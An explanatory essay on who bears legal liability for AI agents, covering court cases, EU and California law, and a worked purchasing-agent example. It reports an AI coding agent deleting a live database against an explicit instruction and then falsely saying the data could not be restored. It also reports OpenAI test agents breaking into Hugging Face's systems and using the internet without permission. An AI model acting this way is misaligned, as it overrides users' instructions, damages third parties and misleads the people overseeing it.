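The court was also cautious because the hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguity in it in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading, a shopper who asked the assistant to buy something might have been helping to commit a federal crime.

A Comet user who picks the goods counts as the person entering Amazon's store, but a robotaxi passenger who picks the destination doesn't count as operating the car. One difference is that Comet runs on the user's computer. Many other agents run on the platform's machines, which contact outside websites directly, and the court left open whether a company with more control over its agent could be the one gaining access. If the answer depends on whose computer makes the connection, a platform could avoid this kind of liability by moving some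 software onto its customers' laptops, without changing what the agent does.

Amazon also complained that Comet didn't identify itself. Browsers send websites a short label called a *user-agent string*, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would show that the assistant was active. Such a label would have let Amazon block it. Websites can't count on agents to provide a signal like the cabin light in a Californian robotaxi, and without one the hotel in Lisbon would have trouble telling an agent from 40 guests.

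The ruling expressly leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does, and it lets Amazon restrict its own users through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves the users, whom Amazon could now pursue. He also recalls that in 2007 Ticketmaster beat a company whose software was used by ticket brokers to buy up tickets, so Amazon might yet win on other grounds.

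Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, Kit Yona reported. A software industry association supported the request, arguing that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an operator is accountable for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August decision had sent the lawsuit back to the district court, where Amazon can continue it without the injunction.

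### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had instructed the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it.

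Replit's agent relied largely on Anthropic's Claude models, but the public response came from Replit. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, called the deletion unacceptable, and promised Lemkin a refund and a review of the incident. Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones, and started work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing their code. Lemkin doesn't appear to have sued, so no court considered whether the model, the platform or the user was to blame.

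Replit was the natural company to respond, because Lemkin had paid it and it could prevent a repeat without changing the model. If Replit blocks the agent's access to the live database, the agent can't delete it, however badly the model follows instructions. But that fix protects only Replit's customers. A model that followed instructions more reliably would help every coding platform built on it, much as one software fix served all ten robotaxi fleets.

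Replit's response was also voluntary, and Lemkin had posted about the deletion to a large online following. Publicity had also prompted Waymo to call Patrick Harral about his damaged car. A customer who had no audience and permanently lost a database might have to rely on Replit's terms of service.

### OpenAI and its own agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the models and was running the agents itself, so it was both developer and operator, as Waymo is with its robotaxis.

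Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI investigated after a security alert on 19 July, connected its agents to the intrusion the next day, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Cruise, by contrast, had known about the dragging within hours and didn't tell the public. OpenAI says its main failure was not noticing the intrusion. One of its teams had seen an agent use the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance.

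On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. That is better disclosure than in the heavily redacted engineering analysis of the Cruise crash. But they studied how the models behaved, not why managers missed the warnings.

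The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to have more access in future, including the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board can compel a company to hand over evidence after a crash.

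State officials have legal powers that METR lacks. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI (Attorney General Sunday's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state argues in its complaint that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security.

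One claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The law can cover statements to the public as well as reports to a regulator.

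The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what counts as a violation:

- 80 incidents × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $400,000
- 100,000 misled Californians × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $500 million

OpenAI would hardly notice the smaller sum. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The other claim is *public nuisance*, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. A judge who accepted it could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which would serve the duties to stop and to fix. This claim may be harder to prove because the July victim was a private company. Bonta answers that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the lawsuit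 singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Evidence that other labs have the same problem would be relevant to what counts as reasonable care, but it wouldn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people. There appears to have been no ruling by early December.

None of the remedies Xinhua lists would pay Hugging Face for its clean-up. Hugging Face would have to make its own claim, though it would know whom to sue.

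### When the platform and the developer are different companies

When Bonta announced the lawsuit, he rejected blaming machines and said that "the people who create and operate" them must accept responsibility, according to a forum's copy of a Wall Street Journal report (Wells (2026), *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI was both the creator and the operator, but in the Lisbon example the model developer is the creator and the platform is the operator.

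If the hotel sues, nobody is likely to avoid liability by blaming the software. The Canadian tribunal and the Ninth Circuit both treated software as something a person or company uses, and any liability in Workday's case would also fall on the company. The travel agency is the easiest target because it offered the agent to the public, much as Air Canada offered its chatbot. But Moffatt was a customer who relied on the airline's website. Because the hotel is a stranger to the agency, it would first have to persuade a court that the agency owed it a duty of care.

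The platform's position is less certain. The reasoning in Mobley depends on discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents, and no such statute protects hotels from surplus bookings. The Ninth Circuit's ruling would help the platform against a hacking claim, at least if the agent ran on the traveller's computer. But the hotel's complaint is about carelessness, which that court did not rule on.

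None of these disputes settles how a platform and a model developer should share a loss. Air Canada's supplier, if it had one, was not discussed in that case. Mobley is suing the vendor of the hiring software, and the Ninth Circuit assigned responsibility among the user, Perplexity and Amazon without discussing who supplied the model. Replit dealt with its customer out of court.

Even with full access to the evidence, dividing the €6,000 could be difficult. Investigators might run the Lisbon booking again 1,000 times and get these results:

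| Version tested | Runs with duplicate bookings |
|---|---|
| The original model and the platform's original instructions | 30 |
| The original model with clearer instructions | 2 |
| A better model with the original instructions | 4 |

The platform could have prevented 28 of the 30 failures (93%) by writing clearer instructions, and the developer could have prevented 26 (87%) by supplying a better model. Because those shares add up to 180%, a court can't use them directly to divide the damages. It would need some other rule, such as charging the party that could have prevented the failures at the lowest cost, which Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. Under that rule, the platform would be liable if the clearer instructions took an afternoon to write and the better model took months to train.

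The platform needs the developer's help to run this test. Developers regularly retire old models, and if this developer had withdrawn the version that made the bookings, the investigators could no longer reproduce the first row of the table.

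## Which fleet-operator duties could apply to agent platforms

The EU's AI Act would do little to help the Lisbon hotel that received 40 surplus bookings. The Act's heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and systems that book hotel rooms aren't classed as high-risk. The hotel would probably have to sue for ordinary negligence instead.

### Roles under the EU's AI Act

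The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, but it calls the Commission's thinking preliminary. Those rules create three roles:

| Role | In the Lisbon example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Model developer | Give firms that build on the model the information they need; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks |
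| System provider | Agent platform | If the system is high-risk, manage its risks and show that it meets the Act's requirements |
| Deployer | Travel agency | If the system is high-risk, supervise it, suspend it when it becomes dangerous and report serious incidents |

A fleet operator could fall into either of the last two rows. A platform that rents agents to other businesses is a provider, while a firm that uses the same agents in its own business is a deployer. One company can also have several roles. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) points out that a company that builds its own model into its own system has both sets of duties.

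Model providers' duties have applied since August 2025, and transparency rules for agents that interact with people have applied since August 2026. The high-risk rules were also due then, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management (European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), since updated).

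Deployers of high-risk systems will have duties much like a fleet operator's. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to competent people with real authority, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. The article doesn't set a response time or limit how many agents one person may oversee.

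A deployer can also become a provider. Suppose a company rents a general office agent and uses it to reject job applicants. The company takes on the provider's duties because it has changed the agent's purpose to a high-risk one, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. The original provider must then hand over technical documents, explain known failures and allow testing. But it doesn't have to do this if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. The customer could then have a provider's duties but little of the knowledge needed to carry them out.

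A disclaimer won't always protect the platform. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. Simply stating that those uses are excluded isn't enough if the same materials show that they are feasible and foreseeable.

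Article 25 specifies who becomes the provider when someone changes a system. It also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its model supplier on information and technical access. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of current law on agents, therefore goes too far in arguing that the separation between provider and deployer collapses when an agent is made of many parts. The bigger gap is that these rules don't apply to an ordinary booking or purchasing agent, even if a platform runs a million of them.

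### Product liability from 9 December

The EU's new product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product even when customers only use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The maker of a defective component is also liable, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A claimant could therefore probably pursue both the agent platform and the developer of the model inside the agent.

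However, only natural persons can claim, and they can't claim for purely financial losses. The Lisbon hotel could not claim, both because it is a business and because it lost only revenue. Jason Lemkin could not claim for his deleted database, even in Europe, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. A rejected job applicant can't use the directive to claim for discrimination. Someone whose agent deleted the only copy of their family photos could claim the cost of restoring them, but not if a free backup existed.

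The directive deals better with software that changes after release. A product stays within its manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can update it, so a model developer can't escape liability for a faulty update by showing that the original release was sound.

Victims also depend on national laws that put the directive into effect. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), and the German parliament passed one in October 2026, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* by the Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026). The Commission has also shelved a separate directive on AI liability, according to Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025). That directive was meant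 to make it easier to prove carelessness in cases like the hotel's.

### California's barred defence and Singapore's guidance

In California, a company can no longer defend itself in a civil case by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, as the tribunal understood it, would therefore fail. But defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can point to the fault of "any other person or entity", according to the text on ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. This means an agent platform and a model developer can still blame each other.

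The trade groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed the bill as premature and warned that it would increase liability, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The bill's sponsor called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Both sides probably overestimated its effect, because the excuse it bars was already weak and claimants still have to prove the rest of their case.

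Singapore has described an operator's job in more detail, but only in voluntary guidance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by its Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, advises companies to limit in advance what their agents can do, assign responsibility to particular people, require human approval at important points, and monitor agents once they are in use. A regulator could turn much of this into licence conditions, but for now the guidance gives injured third parties no right to sue.

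### What model developers' contracts cover

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms for business customers left those customers responsible for how they used a model's output. Both companies promised to defend paying customers against claims that the model or its output infringed intellectual property. Neither made a similar promise about an agent that orders the wrong goods or deletes a database.

In turn, OpenAI's customers had to cover claims against OpenAI over applications they had built on its models. Anthropic's customers had to cover claims over the data they put in and over uses that broke Anthropic's rules. Both developers capped most damages at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous year. They revise these terms often, and large customers can negotiate their own.

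The cap is understandable, because a developer that earns two cents from a hotel booking can't sensibly promise to cover a €6,000 loss when it doesn't know what the agent may buy. But it leaves the platform with most of the risk of a model it can't inspect. The hotel isn't a party to the contract, so the cap wouldn't limit a claim by the hotel against the developer.

### A firm with 5,000 purchasing agents

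Suppose a firm uses a rented model to run 5,000 purchasing agents, one for each of 5,000 restaurants. Each agent places ten orders a day, worth about €200 each, for a total of 50,000 a day. Normally one order in 10,000 is wrong, or five a day. One night the developer updates the model, and the new version sometimes confuses single items with cases of twelve. The error rate rises to 2%, or 1,000 orders a day, and each mistake costs €150 to fix.

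A robotaxi company needs *permission before deployment*, after months of test driving. Testing is far cheaper for the purchasing firm, which could run 100,000 simulated orders before switching to the new model. The old version would get about 10 wrong and the new one about 2,000. Requiring a regulator's approval for every model update would be slow, and excessive for grocery orders. Regulators could more sensibly require the firm to test each version and keep the results, and require permits only for agents that could do serious harm, such as those that control industrial equipment.

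A purchasing agent's *operating domain* is a list of suppliers, products and spending limits rather than a map of streets. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini and Smith, 2026) argues that a provider's first task is a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The firm could then block any order more than three times a restaurant's usual quantity, which would catch nearly all the twelvefold orders. This limit should be in ordinary software outside the model, where the model can't override it.

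A supplier who receives an order for 36 bottles of olive oil instead of 3 needs a *named contact*, and the simplest solution is to put a telephone number on every order. California gives robotaxi companies 30 seconds to answer because an ambulance may be waiting. An hour might be fast enough for a mistaken olive oil order, but not for an agent that transfers money. The person who answers must also be able to halt the agent, since San Francisco's firefighters found that reaching remote staff didn't always get a car moved.

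The *power to stop the fleet* limits the damage. If the orders come in evenly through the day, about 42 an hour are wrong:

- Stopped after 30 minutes: 21 wrong orders, costing about €3,000
- Stopped after 24 hours: 1,000 wrong orders, costing €150,000
- Stopped after a 60-hour weekend: 2,500 wrong orders, costing €375,000

The firm can stop its agents by refusing to send their orders, and can let the harmless ones continue. Agents are easier to stop than cars, because a paused agent doesn't block a road. But 5,000 restaurants may still need food in the morning. The agents' equivalent of a minimal risk condition might be to cancel doubtful orders, place no new ones and alert each restaurant while there's still time to phone a supplier.

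*Incident reports* could cover sudden jumps in the firm's error rate and any action its agents had no permission to take, along with the model version. Reporting every small error, such as a wrong bottle, would overwhelm a regulator. Comparing reports from different platforms would help the regulator locate the fault, which no single platform could do from its own data. If 40 platforms use the same model and only one reports trouble, the cause is probably that platform's own instructions, but if 30 report trouble in the same week, the cause is probably the model.

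*Trained human support* would mean staff who approve unusual orders. If 3% of orders exceed €1,000 and need approval, staff get 1,500 requests a day. At two minutes each, that is 50 hours of work. Nine people on eight-hour shifts would be busy 69% of the time, just under the level at which Cummings and Guerlain expected performance to suffer. Without the quantity limit, the faulty update would turn nearly 1,000 ordinary €200 orders into €2,400 ones that also needed approval. The work would rise to about 83 hours, but the nine people have only 72. Unanswered requests can expire, but tired staff might approve requests without checking them.

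The firm's everyday mistakes cost about €274,000 a year, or €55 per agent, which it can build into its prices. *Insurance* matters more for the bad weekend, which costs €375,000 at once. If the firm pays the developer €20,000 a month and the developer's liability is capped at one year's fees, the firm could recover at most €240,000, even if the developer accepted all the blame. Without insurance, a small firm might go bankrupt and leave its suppliers unpaid. An insurer can't treat the agents as 5,000 separate risks, because one update affects them all, just as the blackout affected all of Waymo's cars.

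### Agents without number plates

Police can identify a robotaxi by its number plate, but a supplier may not know that an order came from software. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems identifiers that the people and services dealing with them could check. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt argues that visibility matters because the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on software that makes opaque decisions very quickly.

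Platforms have a commercial reason to resist identifying their agents, because a shop that can recognise agents can also block them. This is why Amazon's dispute with Perplexity was partly about labels. The identifier could work more like a number plate, which lets the police find a car's owner without revealing the owner's name to passers-by. A website would see only a code, and a registry would release the platform's name after a complaint. Shops could still block every visitor with a code, so a legislature would have to decide whether to allow that.

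Registering each agent would be hard, because a platform can create thousands in minutes and delete them the same day. Arbel and colleagues argue in *How to Count AIs* that AIs can copy themselves, split and vanish, which makes it difficult even to determine which one acted. Registering the platform avoids much of this problem, since a hotel dealing with an agent needs a company to contact rather than the identity of one copy.

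The lack of a territory is less of a problem because the law can apply based on where an agent's effects occur instead of where its software runs. For example, an agent on a server in Virginia might order from a supplier in Spain for a restaurant in Lyon. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act already covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output.

A model that changes without the platform's knowledge is a more serious problem, because the purchasing firm can't test an update it hasn't heard about. Developers could be required to announce updates, keep the old version available for a few months and record which version answered each request. The AI Act's rule on written agreements could lead to such terms, but only for high-risk systems. Nannini and Smith conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in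 ways nobody can trace.

A platform may also *fine-tune* a rented model, which means training it further on the platform's own examples. Minor fine-tuning doesn't make the platform the provider of a new model. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure that the change complies in that case.

Many platforms are also tiny. A robotaxi company needs cars and depots, but two people with a laptop can run 5,000 agents. Staffing a phone line around the clock takes about five people, or €200,000 a year if each costs €40,000. That is €40 per agent for the purchasing firm with 5,000 agents, but €2,000 per agent for a start-up with 100. Small platforms could share a call centre. The duties could also depend on what the agents can do rather than how many there are, since ten agents that move millions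 of euros need closer supervision than 5,000 that buy vegetables.

Because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, its developer cannot stop or repair agents that use it. If the developer gives the model away outside any commercial activity, the product liability directive already places liability on the company that builds it into a product. It is less clear who is liable when a commercial developer gives a model away to attract customers.

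Duties on platforms would not reach people who run agents on their own computers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests that cloud computing companies and the services agents rely on could help trace these people. A payment company might, for example, refuse agents without an identifier. A fraudster could disguise an agent as a human shopper, just as criminals put false plates on cars, but honest operators would still be easier to find.

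### The case for the platform

The platform decides what an agent may do. In the olive oil example, a limit on quantities would prevent most of the damage and might take a programmer an afternoon. The model developer can't set that limit because it doesn't know how much oil a restaurant usually buys. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that model developers can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model has particular tools and works in a particular setting.

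The platform can also stop one misbehaving agent without disturbing the rest. Hacker and Holweg want regulators to focus more on what they call the orchestration layer, the software that divides a task among several agents and checks their work. A platform usually controls that layer, and a fault there may not show up in tests of the model alone.

If developers had to pay for all the harm, platforms would have less reason to restrict their agents. Developers would also have to recover the cost from their customers. They could raise prices for everyone, so people who use the model to edit essays would help pay for agents' purchasing mistakes. Or they could monitor how each customer uses the model and charge accordingly, which many businesses would dislike.

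The main weakness of this case is that it assumes the platform can understand the model well enough to anticipate its failures. A quantity limit works because a twelvefold order is easy to recognise. A platform would have more trouble guarding against a model that subtly favoured one supplier, particularly without access to the training data.

### The case for the model developer

If the developer had tested its update on orders by the case, no platform would have needed to catch the mistake. Suppose 2,000 platforms use the model, and testing an update thoroughly would cost the developer €1 million or each platform €5,000. Together, the platforms would spend €10 million to find the same fault, and the smallest would probably skip the test. The developer is then the cheapest cost avoider, as with the ten robotaxi fleets. Hacker and Holweg, who want more oversight of orchestration, agree that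 dealing with some risks once at the source is cheaper and more effective.

Developers are also easier to supervise. Only a few are leading developers, and the EU's AI Office oversees their models centrally, while national authorities would have to keep track of thousands of platforms. A developer knows what it changed in its model and may see the same failure across many customers. The largest developers can pay for damage that would bankrupt a start-up.

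*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) goes furthest, proposing that developers of the most advanced models alone should be liable for catastrophes, without proof of fault, up to a limit and with compulsory insurance. The proposal follows nuclear law, which in many countries makes the plant's operator solely liable so that victims and insurers know who must pay. But nuclear law generally protects the companies that designed and supplied the reactor, so it isn't an obvious precedent for making developers liable.

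Making the developer solely liable would also excuse a platform that gave its agents unlimited spending power. Except in catastrophes, the developer could instead be liable only for faults that appear on many platforms after the same update. The purchasing firm would pay its suppliers first, then recover the money from the developer if other platforms had reported the same twelvefold orders. The law would have to override the developer's cap on damages, and someone would have to collect the reports.
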